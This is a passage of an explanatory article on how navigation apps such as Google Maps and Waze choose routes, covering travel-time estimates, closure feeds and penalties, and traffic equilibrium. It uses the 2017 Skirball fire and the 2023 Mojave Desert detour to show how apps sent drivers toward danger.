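# When Navigation Apps Send Drivers into Danger: Route Optimization and Individual Safety

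## How navigation apps choose a route

A navigation app finds a route between two places on a digital road map and guides a driver along it. Well-known examples are Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, which Google owns. Robotaxis, which have no human driver, depend on the same kind of program. In *Google Maps 101*, Lau (2020), a Google product manager, reported that people drive over a billion kilometers a day with Google Maps.

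Most of these trips end without incident, but in some documented cases an app led drivers toward a wildfire, into floodwater, onto a desert track or to a bridge that no longer existed. In others, the route suited the driver but brought heavy traffic to a residential street. Explaining these cases requires some knowledge of how a routing program compares routes.

The program gives every route a number called the route cost, which is mostly travel time, and picks the route with the lowest one. Route cost is the program's objective, the quantity its designers built it to minimize. An objective can differ from what people want. A driver wants to arrive unharmed and without wasting time, but only the time is easy to measure from a distance. Designers therefore use travel time as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters.

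### Roads as a graph

A routing program represents a road map as a graph, in the mathematical sense of a set of points joined by lines. The points, or nodes, are junctions, and the lines, or segments, are the stretches of road between them. Each segment has a number called its cost, and the route cost is the sum of the costs of the route's segments.

Here is a town with four places and five roads:

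| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Home to School | 4 |
| Home to Mill | 10 |
| School to Mill | 3 |
| School to Work | 14 |
| Mill to Work | 5 |

The standard way to find the fastest route from Home to Work is a method that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It works outward from the start and always extends the quickest partial route found so far. From Home, School is 4 minutes away and Mill is 10. No other way to School can be quicker, because every other way begins with the 10-minute road to Mill. The program therefore fixes School at 4 minutes and checks the roads that leave it. The road to Mill takes 3 minutes, so Mill is now 7 minutes from Home instead of 10. The road to Work takes 14 minutes, which puts Work 18 minutes from Home. Mill is the next nearest, and the road from there to Work takes 5 minutes, which reduces the time to Work from 18 minutes to 12. The fastest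 route goes through School and Mill and takes 12 minutes, compared with 15 through Mill alone and 18 through School alone.

Real graphs are far larger. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025), a paper on explaining route choices to drivers, uses a graph of Washington State's road network with 7.4 million nodes and 15.4 million links. In this graph, each node stands for a road segment and each link for a permitted move, such as a turn. Programs take shortcuts to search such graphs quickly. Waze's *Routing server*, a guide volunteers wrote partly from observation, cites a 2011 statement by the company's support staff that the search heavily favors main roads once it is more than 10 kilometers from either end of the trip.

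Apart from such shortcuts, the search is exact arithmetic on the numbers in the map. If the road from School to Mill is actually a washed-out track, but the map still lists it as 3 minutes, the program will return the same 12-minute route. A bad route therefore usually comes from a wrong number on a segment, or from something the number leaves out, rather than from an error in the search.

Travel times can also lead an app to route drivers through side streets, even if no designer chose that behavior or wrote a rule favoring those streets. Waze keeps a separate crossing time for each direction of travel and each exit at the far end of a segment, according to Waze's *Traffic data*, so a left turn with a long wait counts as slower than going straight. It does not store the locations of traffic lights, but a long wait at a light increases the segment's crossing time. If the segment becomes slow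 enough, the app calculates that a longer route through side streets is faster. Planners call the result cut-through traffic, meaning through traffic that leaves main roads for local streets to save time.

### Where the travel times come from

Map companies estimate traffic speed from probe data, the positions and speeds that phones and vehicles report as they move. Most segment times are based on data from phones. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) presented the idea to the public as a small favor among drivers, since data from a phone in a traffic jam could help warn the people behind. Search Engine Land's *Google Now Using You To Provide Traffic Data To Maps* reported that each phone sent anonymous speed readings, and that Google combined readings from thousands of phones to show live traffic.

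According to Waze's *Where do speed estimates come from?*, the company usually averages the live readings on a segment over five minutes, which describes current traffic well but predicts traffic an hour later poorly. A driver on a long trip will reach the last segments well after these readings are out of date, so the program needs a forecast for those segments.

Traffic estimates rely heavily on historical speeds. Lau gives the example of the 280 freeway in Northern California, where vehicles typically travel at 65 miles per hour between 6 and 7 in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google uses machine learning to combine these patterns with live conditions. It also worked with DeepMind, an AI lab owned by the same parent company, on a model that forecasts slowdowns. *How Does Google Maps Predict Traffic?* (Oliveto, July 2026) describes the same mixture of phone data, history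 and AI. According to Google's developer documentation, short trips depend largely on live data, while the more distant parts of a long trip rely more on historical data. Estimates for roads that few phones travel also rely more on historical data.

Lau reports that Google's predicted arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips. Lau does not define "accurate", but the figure is plausible for ordinary driving. It is weak evidence about rarely used roads or unusual days, because most trips follow roads that thousands of other phones have covered that week. The predictions could be accurate for nearly all trips and still be badly wrong for a mountain track.

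When a road segment has no recent traffic data, navigation programs estimate its speed from other sources. *Speed value for ETA and Isoline calculation for cars and trucks*, published by the mapping company HERE, lists the order in which its program uses them. Live traffic comes first, followed by the historical pattern for that day of the week, month and quarter of an hour, and then a reference speed that HERE derives from the class of the road, a speed category and the country. Waze falls back on the speed limit, which a volunteer editor has entered or the system infers from the road type. Valhalla, an open-source routing program, uses the posted limit from the public map OpenStreetMap, or a default for the category of road if no limit is listed.

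This last resort matters most on minor roads, where speed measurements are scarcest. According to *Annual Free-Flow Speeds per Network Link*, one data vendor, Replica, had a measured off-peak speed in its 2022 data for about 95% of segments in the top class of road but only 51% in the fourth class.

A default speed can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose a map lists a 10-kilometer track as a minor rural road with a default speed of 50 kilometers per hour. The program will estimate 12 minutes for it. If ruts and loose stones hold a car to 10 kilometers per hour, the track takes an hour, and the program's data would not show the difference until enough people had driven it. The information needed to treat such estimates cautiously often exists. HERE attaches a confidence value between 0 and 1 to its traffic speeds. Values above 0.7 indicate live speeds, values between 0.5 and 0.7 indicate historical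 speeds, and anything lower is just the speed limit. But when a program adds up the minutes for a route, it treats guesses and measurements alike unless its designers decide otherwise.

Sparse data can also make a fast road look slow. The volunteers' guide to Waze's routing describes a road that most users drive at 5 p.m., when traffic moves at 12 miles per hour. At 10 a.m. the road is clear and traffic could move at 60, but the program has almost no morning readings, so it estimates a speed close to 12 and sends the driver another way.

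Empty roads are harder to assess. Live speeds come from vehicles on the road, so a road that drivers have just abandoned generates no slow readings. A program that follows HERE's order of preference would then use the historical pattern, which is the speed on a normal day. If a few cars are still using the road, they may well be moving freely, and their readings will make it look like an excellent route. Speed is therefore an unreliable proxy for passability when a road is empty because something is wrong with it.

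### Closures

Probe data alone cannot show whether a road is open, so map companies also use closure feeds, which are streams of closure notices from authorities or users. Waze lists its sources as volunteer editors, partner organizations such as transport agencies, its own staff, app users, and automatic detection, which looks for road segments where traffic has vanished. Automatic detection partly solves the problem of telling a closed road from an empty one. It should work best on busy roads, because a few minutes without a Waze user is very weak evidence of a closure on a road that carries one such user an hour.

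Official feeds have grown unevenly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's Volpe Center keeps a registry of feeds that report road works in a common format. The registry had 40 active feeds as of June 2026, according to the center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). The center expected to publish equivalent formats for incidents and weather only in the fall of that year. Governments can also use other channels. Esri's *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* (2026) announced that users of the company's mapping software could now send closures to Google Maps and Waze, and that more than 100 communities already contributed closure data. A closure that an authority sends to either app should appear on both, although Waze advises partners to send it to both "to be sure".

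A closure notice sent by an authority can fail to take effect. Waze's software has to match each closure in a feed to a segment on its own map. According to Waze's *All the info on “Map problems” from Partner Feeds*, when the software finds no match, perhaps because the two maps use different street names, it creates no closure and a person has to review the case. When a driver reports a closure, that driver gets a new route at once, but other drivers see the closure on the map only after more users report it, as Waze's *Report road closures* explains.

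Closures can also lapse while the road is still closed. Waze automatically suspends a closure when a significant number of vehicles enter the segment within a short time, and restores it when very few do. In the company's example, a closure runs from 7 to 10 in the evening. Waze detects traffic at 8:30 and suspends the closure, then restores it at 8:35 after five minutes without traffic. This is useful because road works finish early and officials forget to cancel notices, which would otherwise leave the map full of outdated closures. But drivers who go around a barrier can make the app treat a closed road as open for everyone behind them. Waze exempts only closures that carry a special mark for restricted lanes.

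### Penalties and hard constraints

An active closure is a hard constraint, meaning the app excludes the road no matter how much time it would save. The app treats most other drawbacks, if it considers them at all, as penalties. A penalty makes a road less attractive, but a large enough time saving can outweigh it.

Waze's guide for map editors distinguishes penalties from outright prohibitions. Penalties add from seconds to hours to a route's time when Waze compares routes, but they are left out of the arrival time shown to the driver. Closures, firm turn bans, one-way rules, railroads and footpaths prevent routing outright. The guide lists unpaved segments among the penalties, even for a user who has selected "don't allow unpaved roads". Google's approach appears to be similar. Lau writes that Google Maps is "less likely to recommend" a road of gravel, dirt or mud.

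The town with five roads shows what this means in practice. Suppose that the road from School to Mill is a dirt track.

- If a closure removes the track, the best remaining route goes by Mill alone and takes 15 minutes.
- If the track has a penalty of 2 minutes, the route over it costs 12 + 2 = 14, which still beats 15. The driver goes over the track, and the screen shows 12 minutes.
- If the penalty is 5 minutes, the route over the track costs 17, and the driver takes the 15-minute route on good roads.

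If a traffic jam raises the time from Home to Mill from 10 minutes to 30, the route through Mill alone takes 35 minutes, while the one through School alone still takes 18. The route over the track counts as 17 minutes with the penalty included, so the program picks it again. A penalty that keeps drivers off a poor road on a normal day can therefore fail when the main road is blocked, which is also when the most drivers are looking for another way.

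Waze's guide gives a historical reason for using penalties rather than strict prohibitions. The same program had to work both on maps that editors had carefully corrected and on maps that the company had imported without correction. Many restrictions on the uncorrected maps were probably mistakes, and enforcing them strictly would have left some drivers with no route. Waze made its firm turn bans absolute only as the map improved. Strict rules depend on accurate data, and wrongly forbidding a road also does harm, for example to the people who live on it.

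### One driver's time and everyone's time

Mainstream apps minimize the travel time of the individual driver who asks for a route, not the total time of all drivers. Waze's *Routing penalties* describes the calculation as a search for the lowest-cost route, where cost on the "fastest" setting is mainly travel time. The fuel-saving mode in Google Maps similarly looks for the route that minimizes the driver's own emissions, which the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* distinguishes from minimizing the emissions of traffic as a whole. Exceptions include an experiment in what Google Research calls network-aware routing.

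An ordinary navigation app chooses a route to save the individual driver's time. When it sends someone down a dangerous road, the explanation therefore cannot be that the driver was sacrificed to keep traffic flowing smoothly. The interests of individual drivers and of traffic as a whole do conflict, but in a different way.

Transport researchers describe route choice with two idealized traffic patterns. In user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching routes alone. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) defines it as the pattern in which all routes in use take equally long and any unused route would take longer. System optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time over all drivers.

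The two can differ even with only two roads. Suppose commuters can use a street through a town or a highway around it. The street is short but fills up quickly. If a share x of the drivers use the street, their trip takes 60x minutes. The rest use the highway, and their trip takes 40 + 20(1 − x) minutes.

At user equilibrium both roads take the same time, so 60x = 40 + 20(1 − x). That gives 80x = 60 and x = 0.75. Three quarters of the drivers go through the town, and every trip takes 45 minutes.

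The system optimum is the split of drivers that minimizes the average trip time. This average is the sum of the time on each road multiplied by the share of drivers on it, or x · 60x + (1 − x)(60 − 20x), which simplifies to 80x² − 80x + 60. It is lowest at x = 0.5.

| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers on the town street | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Minutes on the town street | 45 | 30 |
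| Minutes on the highway | 45 | 50 |
| Average minutes per driver | 45 | 40 |

The average trip becomes five minutes shorter, but only because the half of the drivers who stay on the street save 15 minutes each, while the half on the highway lose five. Some of the highway drivers have moved there from the street, and the rest were there all along and now share it with more cars. The optimum is also unstable, because any driver on the highway could save almost 20 minutes by switching to the street. An app that chooses the fastest route for that driver will recommend the switch, and if enough drivers accept, the trip will again take everyone 45 minutes.

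The gap between the patterns comes from an externality, which is a harm that a choice causes to people who had no part in it. With 1,000 drivers, each additional car on the street delays every other car there by 3.6 seconds. At user equilibrium the street has 750 cars, so a driver who chooses it delays the others by about 45 minutes in total. An extra car on the highway delays 250 others by 1.2 seconds each, or 5 minutes in total. Either road takes the driver 45 minutes, but adding the delay to others brings the total to 90 minutes for the street and 50 for the highway. At the system optimum, these totals are equal, at 60 minutes each. *Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), has a section on externalities in its comparison of user equilibrium with system optimum.

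Researchers measure this inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. In the example it is 45/40, or 1.125. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, as it does here, the ratio can never exceed 4/3, however large the network. The example would reach that limit if the highway took 60 minutes regardless of traffic and the street still took 60x. At equilibrium, everyone would take the street and need 60 minutes. At the system optimum, drivers would split evenly, with half taking 30 minutes and the other half 60, for an average of 45. The ratio would then be 60/45, or 4/3.

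Real roads cope well with traffic up to a point and then slow down sharply, so travel times do not rise linearly. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) note in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* that the limit is about 2.15 when travel times rise with the fourth power of traffic, which some researchers regard as a reasonable model of roads. These figures are worst cases and do not measure how inefficient traffic is in an actual city.

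Monnot and colleagues used data from a national science program in Singapore in which more than 50,000 students carried a small sensor for a week in 2015 or 2016. The sensor determined its position from nearby Wi-Fi networks every 13 seconds, and from this the researchers worked out each student's home, school, route and means of transport. They then divided the total recorded time of the morning trips to school by the total time Google's directions service gave for the same trips. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22, depending on whether they used Google's times for light or heavy traffic. It was close to 1 for public transport but much higher for cars, at 1.40 against Google's times in heavy traffic and 1.94 against those in light traffic.

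Monnot and colleagues call this ratio an empirical price of anarchy and find it close to the theoretical values. That comparison calls for some caution, because Google's time for a trip is the fastest that one driver could manage in given traffic, and nobody computed the traffic pattern that would minimize total travel time for all of Singapore. The ratio directly measures how far the students' trips fell short of good individual directions. A low ratio also would not prove that traffic flows well. In a town whose only road is jammed, user equilibrium and system optimum are the same, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

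The study also compared each student's travel time with that of the fastest student who left the same neighborhood at about the same time for the same school by the same means of transport. Among students who were not already the fastest, the median potential saving was 4 minutes and 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, excluding the most extreme 5% of values. About 94% of the students who always used the same means of transport also kept to the same route. This is roughly what one would expect near user equilibrium. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2022) is a later, peer-reviewed version of the work.

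Some evidence suggests that apps push traffic toward user equilibrium. Bittihn and Schadschneider cite analyses of GPS data suggesting that routing apps make travel time the most important factor in drivers' choices. In their own earlier simulations, drivers who all relied on live traffic information settled into user equilibrium when traffic was light, but in heavier traffic the pattern fluctuated around it. Their paper concerns Braess's paradox, the finding that a new road can lengthen every driver's trip when each one picks the fastest route. In one simulated network, the longest trip at user equilibrium took about 764 time steps without the extra road and between 895 and 978 with it.

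Both patterns are calculated from drivers' travel times alone, without considering the effects on residents. People who live on the town street would presumably like x to be zero, which would put every driver on the highway for 60 minutes. The system optimum happens to help them by taking a third of the cars off their street, but no term in the formula represents them, and with other numbers the optimum could increase traffic there. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) reports that when many drivers follow such services, vehicles crowd onto fewer roads, which concentrates congestion and emissions in particular districts.

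The route calculation also leaves out the driver's safety unless a designer adds a term for it. Suppose the town street crosses a stream that floods. The formula for the street's travel time, 60x, does not include the depth of the water. As drivers see the flood and turn back, x falls, and so does the calculated time. When only one driver in ten still takes the street, the calculated time is 6 minutes for the street and 58 for the highway.

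## The Skirball fire, Los Angeles, 2017

In December 2017, a wildfire in Los Angeles closed a major freeway and forced residents out of the hills beside it. Drivers looking for another route soon complained that their navigation apps were sending them into the evacuated streets.

The Skirball fire started before dawn on Wednesday, December 6, in the Sepulveda Pass, where Interstate 405 crosses the hills between the San Fernando Valley and the west side of the city. Bel-Air, a wealthy neighborhood with narrow canyon roads, lies just east of the freeway. Several larger fires were already burning in the region. One of them, the Creek fire near Sylmar, had reached 11,000 acres. Ducharme (2017) also reported that off-ramps were closed along part of Interstate 210.

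### The closures and the police warning

The times below come from LAFD's summary *Skirball Fire Update* (2017), 23ABC News's running log (2017), the Los Angeles Times (2017), and an account of a USA TODAY reporter's drive published by KARE 11 (2017).

| Time on December 6 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:52 a.m. | Firefighters respond to a brush fire beside the 405 |
| About 5:00 a.m. | Officials close the northbound lanes |
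| 6:45 a.m. | Police report evacuations around three Bel-Air streets |
| 7:10 a.m. | The mayor's announcement of a mandatory evacuation zone appears in the log |
| About 8:30 a.m. | A resident inside the zone receives a phone alert with its borders |
| 9:00 a.m. | The southbound lanes reopen |
| Midmorning | Waze directs the USA TODAY reporter into Bel-Air |
| 1:30 p.m. | The freeway closure ends |

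The evacuation zone ran from the freeway east to Roscomare Road and from Mulholland Drive south to Sunset Boulevard. It held more than 700 homes, according to Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017). With the freeway closed, thousands of drivers tried other routes through the hills, the insurance news site Carrier Management (2017) reported.

That day the Los Angeles Police Department asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were steering people onto "more open routes", in the Los Angeles Times wording that the NZ Herald (2017) repeated. Those routes were streets in burning neighborhoods. By Thursday the department had softened the advice. Officer Mike Lopez said in CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) that drivers could still use the apps but should be cautious near the fires. A sergeant added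 that officers were standing at key junctions to keep motorists from driving into danger by mistake.

### What drivers saw and what others inferred

The best-documented case is that of the USA TODAY reporter, who asked Waze for a route to the Getty Center on the way to cover the fire. People normally reach the museum by the 405, but Waze suggested back streets through Bel-Air, starting with a turn onto Bellagio Road. A police officer at that intersection was turning drivers away because the road led toward the fire. The app showed no closure on the route and no sign of a fire. The resident who received the 8:30 alert also lived on Bellagio Road, and his neighbors had been packing their cars since about 6 a.m.

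Drivers' posts on Twitter described two failures. Some people wrote that Waze was leading drivers around the freeway and into the burning neighborhoods. Others complained that the apps still treated the 405 as open, and one named Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps. This second failure came from a missing closure on one of the city's best-known roads and had nothing to do with empty streets. Another driver tried to report the freeway closure, but Waze rejected the report because the driver was outside the area. The posts are weaker evidence than the reporter's test, since most give neither the full route nor the time, and at least one reads like a joke.

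Police accounts differ on whether apps led drivers into the fire. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at roadblocks had turned back cars whose drivers were following apps. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) cited officials who said apps had routed some drivers into burning neighborhoods. However, police spokesperson Rosario Herrera said in Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps* that the department knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to a fire, and that the warning was preventive. The simplest explanation that fits these accounts is that apps sent drivers toward the fire and roadblocks stopped most or all of them.

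No one is known to have been injured because of the routing. The fire department's final count was three minor injuries, all to firefighters, and no deaths. The fire destroyed six structures and burned 422 acres.

Outsiders can only infer why the apps chose these streets. LAist suggested that the apps may have favored roads in the path of the flames because they were empty. Two days after the fire began, a motion by the city councilman Paul Koretz stated as fact that the apps recommended streets in evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic" (Koretz, 2017). The companies' statements to the press did not include the speeds or route scores behind the directions, so no one outside the companies could check this explanation.

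However, the Los Angeles Times reported that the freeway closure had jammed many roads in and around the evacuation zone, and a police spokesman described congestion deep inside the zone. Phones in the stuck cars would have reported slow speeds, so the explanation can hold only for some streets at some hours.

### Why an evacuated street looks fast

A calculation shows how the error could arise. Three miles of jammed freeway at 5 miles per hour take 36 minutes. Two miles of empty street at 25 miles per hour take 4.8 minutes. A program that minimizes travel time will choose the street because it saves 31.2 minutes, far more than most detours save.

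Traffic speed usually indicates whether a road is passable. A crash, a fallen tree or a burst water main slows cars, and the app detects the delay from data sent by drivers' phones. Once a street is evacuated, the cars that would have supplied this data are gone, so the app still shows the street as fast and open.

But the street's emptiness accounts for only a small part of the time saved. If nobody had evacuated and local traffic had been moving at 15 miles per hour, the two miles would have taken 8 minutes, still 28 minutes less than the freeway. The street would have lost its advantage only if its traffic had slowed to about 3.3 miles per hour, matching the freeway's 36 minutes. An app could well have sent drivers through Bel-Air that morning even if every resident had stayed home. LAist noted that people living along the pass had complained for years about Waze traffic on their canyon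 roads.

Giving less weight to a street's lack of traffic would remove 3.2 minutes of the street's 31.2-minute advantage over the freeway. A penalty on residential streets would have to exceed 31.2 minutes to keep drivers on the freeway. A closure would exclude the street regardless of the time saved, but someone would first have to enter it on the map.

### The delay between the order and the map

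Drivers are exposed from the time a road becomes dangerous until the app stops recommending it, and an evacuation order usually comes during that period. Waze told USA TODAY that, on any given day, the affected neighborhoods would have appeared as off limits within an hour or two. Counting from the 7:10 announcement, that would have been between 8:10 and 9:10. The reporter was still getting directions into Bel-Air at midmorning, and a Waze spokesperson, Chelsea Russo, said that the company had "worked really hard Wednesday afternoon" to update its maps.

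If an app sends one car a minute toward a closed street, a delay of one to two hours in mapping the closure sends 60 to 120 cars there. If the closure reaches the map only at noon, 290 cars are sent. In Bel-Air, most of these drivers would have met a police officer and lost some time. They would also have added traffic at the gates that evacuees and fire engines needed. On a road without an officer, each of them could have driven on toward the fire.

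Part of the delay came from the city government. Officials at the Los Angeles Department of Transportation told LAist that a closure report went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before it reached Waze. The department did not work with Google Maps, which took some of its alerts from Waze. No one sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. Checks matter because a false closure report could force evacuees off a good road, but each check lengthens the time the app recommends a closed street.

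Waze's count of closed road segments kept rising long after the mayor named the zone. It was about 110 on Thursday morning, roughly a day after the announcement. Russo put it at about 150 later that day, and by Friday afternoon it was about 443, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). These totals cover the Los Angeles area fires together, so some of the increase may come from new closures elsewhere. Growth of the Skirball zone is unlikely to explain the increase, because police began letting residents back into parts of it on Thursday evening.

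During the reopening, a map that marked each road as either open or closed would have been wrong for some drivers. According to the LAPD's *Skirball Fire Evacuation Update NR17367ti* (2017), Roscomare Road was open to residents only, and drivers could not turn west from one stretch of it into the neighborhoods. People on Bellagio Road could reach only the streets to its south.

### Did the delay come from official data?

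Waze said that it depends on its official partners and users to report closures. In a statement, the company said that this became more challenging as the fires "moved rapidly and changed course", and that the process had "worked as efficiently as it could". Google said more generally that it used both algorithms and manual methods to account for road closures. Russo also said that the police warning relied on information from Wednesday morning.

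The timeline supports part of this defense. The city's checks were slow, and the apps never received the zone's borders. The fire also grew quickly, from about 10 acres at 5 a.m. to 50 acres at 5:50 and 150 by 9:50.

The evacuation zone, however, stayed the same as the flames moved. Its four borders were public by 7:10 on Wednesday morning, and a fire department notice that YubaNet (2017) posted at 7:58 the next morning listed the same four. Anyone could have marked the zone on a street map. Officials had closed the freeway earlier, at about 5 a.m., but drivers reported that the apps still routed them onto it.

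Waze could also close roads on its map without the city's help. The transportation department had identified only 13 of Waze's first 110 closures, according to figures Waze gave Jalopnik. The other 97 presumably came from volunteer map editors, users and staff. A shortage of official data explains why closures did not appear automatically, but not why Bellagio Road was still open on Waze's map hours after a public announcement. Neither the city nor Waze had made anyone responsible for entering the announced closures on the map.

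Koretz blamed the software. He told City News Service, in remarks that MyNewsLA published, that the apps had steered drivers into "life-threatening danger" and congested streets that officials were trying to clear, and that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent it. The programs already excluded roads that the map listed as closed, so they mostly lacked the data and the arrangements for delivering it. In his written motion, Koretz came closer to this problem by asking the fire and transportation departments to report on their efforts to coordinate with app developers.

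In June 2018, the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) voted 22 to 0 to support the motion and asked the city to take it up again because it was still waiting in the Public Safety Committee. After the Getty fire of October 2019, ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reported the same complaint that apps were sending drivers where they should not go.

### Fire outlines and evacuation zones in the apps

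Google began showing wildfire outlines in Search and Maps in August 2020, after a trial in California the year before. Its software draws the outlines using heat data from weather satellites and updates them about once an hour. In its launch post, Google said that Maps would also warn people approaching an active blaze. Boise State Public Radio's *Google Maps to show wildfire locations, emergency contacts* (2021) reported on another map layer for active fires. The outlines now also appear during driving navigation, according to Google Research's *Wildfire boundary tracking*.

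These features would have told the USA TODAY reporter that there was a fire if satellites had detected it, but they are less suited to choosing a street. Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas* gives a resolution of about 4 to 6 kilometers. A 4-kilometer square covers 16 square kilometers, while the whole Skirball fire covered 1.7. Google also cautions that the outline is not an evacuation zone and may be several miles off. Its help page for Google Maps describes an alert for anyone who selects a route into an affected area, which leaves the decision to the driver. Because the outlines are so coarse, a warning is easier to justify than an automatic closure, which could block roads that people need to escape.

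Evacuation zones are better suited to closures because officials draw them along streets. Genasys, an emergency-alert software company, runs a system formerly called Zonehaven that divides communities into zones with fixed names and borders. Waze received zones from this system during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Nobody had sent the apps this kind of data in 2017.

### The fires of January 2025 and later evidence

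The Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 killed more than 30 people and destroyed thousands of homes. *Building Resilient Communities*, Waze's own account of its work in the fires, reports closures on about 5,000 road segments, which affected 177,500 drives, and 195 evacuation zones, which 17,100 drivers viewed. Waze also sent shelter locations to 2.5 million drivers. Google (2025) said both Google Maps and Waze showed closures and shelters.

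The number of closures was more than ten times the highest figure from 2017, although these fires were also far more destructive. The figures measure how much information Waze distributed, but how long drivers were exposed to danger depends on how quickly a closure appeared in the app after an order. Waze's account does not include that delay or the number of drivers whom the app sent toward a fire before a closure appeared. The account is therefore good evidence that the data connection had improved, but weak evidence about the safety of the routes.

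A faster connection also cannot deliver an order before officials issue it. An independent review for the county found that issuing an evacuation order took 20 to 30 minutes, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*. At one car a minute, that means 20 to 30 cars before any feed could carry the order. Carrier Management (2025) reported that only four staff members had training on the county's new alert software. Officials also had trouble locating the flames. The review's highlights, published by Los Angeles County, describe fire and police crews struggling to tell the public where the fire was, especially in the Eaton fire, where wind grounded surveillance aircraft almost immediately.

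Directions from people on the scene could be wrong too. KQED (2025) reported that police sent one woman west along Sunset Boulevard, toward the Palisades Highlands, before other responders turned her back east. Her trip to a relative's house took eight hours. In Pacific Palisades the main difficulty was a shortage of roads, which no choice of route could have fixed. A researcher in the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* concluded that "there just weren't enough ways out." Evacuees from both sides of Sunset Boulevard had to converge on it.

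It is also unclear how many evacuees follow an app. Wong, Broader and Shaheen (2020), in *Review of California Wildfire Evacuations from 2017 to 2019*, surveyed 589 people affected by three sets of California fires, including those of December 2017. Between 8% and 19%, depending on the fire, used GPS navigation to choose a route. These figures may understate the effect of apps on a day like December 6, because many of the drivers on the Bel-Air detour were commuters from elsewhere, and a survey of people affected by the fires could easily miss them. Habits may also have changed since then.

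For drivers who follow an app, when they leave may matter as much as which route they take. In traffic simulations, Zhao and Wong found that having residents leave in phases reduced the number of vehicles exposed to fire by over 90% but made the whole evacuation slightly longer. They also recommended that agencies partner with routing services.

Evidence from 2026 is mostly about what apps can do, not how well they performed in a particular fire. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) reports that many of the platforms it evaluated could not display outside data on fire perimeters and evacuation zones. The platforms accepted places to visit but not areas to avoid. The team therefore built its own tool on OpenRouteService, an open-source routing program. The tool combines active fire perimeters, evacuation areas and reported hazards into one forbidden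 region and returns only routes that stay outside it. Such a rule would have kept the USA TODAY reporter off Bellagio Road if the zone had been in the data. It needs an exception for trips that start inside the zone, since every route out would otherwise be forbidden.

California is also changing how it publishes evacuation information. In June 2026, Genasys announced that it would exchange data with AwareCA, an app the state's fire agency had chosen as its public safety information platform. This should give residents and visitors a single official source for evacuation zones across the state. Drivers who check only their navigation app will benefit if that app shows the same zones in time.

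## The Mojave Desert detour, 2023, and other routes around blocked highways

In Los Angeles, apps directed drivers into Bel-Air partly because their maps lacked closures that officials had announced. But an app can also lead drivers into danger when its information about the highway is correct. If a highway is closed or jammed, the app has to offer another route, and in open country the next fastest road on the map may be a dirt track. The best-known example happened in the Mojave Desert, near the California-Nevada border.

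### The shortcut of November 19, 2023

On Sunday, November 19, 2023, authorities closed part of Interstate 15, the main road between Las Vegas and Southern California, because of dust storms. Drivers could see almost nothing, according to ABC30's *I-15 Freeway closed near California-Nevada line because of dust storms* (2023), and the winds delayed more than 600 flights at the Las Vegas airport. Traffic was heavy because Las Vegas had just hosted a Formula One race.

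Shelby Easler and her family were driving home from the race when Google Maps offered them another route. The app estimated that it would save 50 minutes on a drive of about five and a half hours, according to KTVZ's *Google Maps mistake leaves dozens of families stranded in the desert*. The family also "thought it would be safer to avoid the dust storm," Easler said in an interview that Thai PBS World relayed.

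The route became a dirt track on which cars moved at less than 10 miles per hour. In a post quoted in FOX Business' *Multiple cars stranded after Google Maps leads them 'straight into the desert'*, Easler said the cars were moving at about 2 miles per hour because the ground was wrecking them. Stranded families called 911, but TechSpot reported that the California Highway Patrol declined to come because the storm had left it too busy. Easler's group then tried to turn around through sand and bushes. A tire came off its rim, and the family waited hours for a tow truck and flew home. Everyone got out safely, though Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*, put the damage at $5,000.

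Drivers heading toward Las Vegas got a similar detour. Paul Witman, a retired professor of information technology, was on his way to the city's airport when Google Maps told him to leave the freeway at an isolated exit. Witman recalls in *Trust but verify your online maps and directions* that the detour was about 40 miles long and would supposedly save 56 minutes. Freeway traffic was slow but still moving. A mile and a half up the detour, a driver coming back flagged him down and said the road ahead was closed. Witman turned around and took two hours to drive the mile and a half back to the freeway.

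Estimates of how many cars took the detour vary. NDTV mentions about a dozen, FOX 11 Los Angeles mentions dozens in *Google Maps detour between LA and Las Vegas sends family into Mojave*, and Witman cites news reports of thousands. The low figures are probably for the cars stuck near the Easlers, and the high ones for everyone who left the freeway that day.

Google apologized and said it would no longer route drivers down those roads when they travel between Las Vegas and Barstow, a California town on the freeway. This amounts to a hard constraint on a few roads for trips between those two places, which fixes the known error but does not help drivers on other tracks.

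### Why trouble on a highway brings out bad routes

*Google Maps Sends Drivers into Nevada Desert After Interstate Closure* (2023), a post on the map blog The Map Room, treats the case as a kind of failure that occurs when a road is closed or jammed. The program then recommends routes it would normally rank too low, and more drivers are caught unprepared.

Witman's figures allow a rough reconstruction of the app's estimate. Suppose the stretch of freeway that the detour replaced took 120 minutes that afternoon instead of the usual 40. To save 56 minutes, the detour had to take 64, so the app's estimate implied an average speed of 37.5 miles per hour on it.

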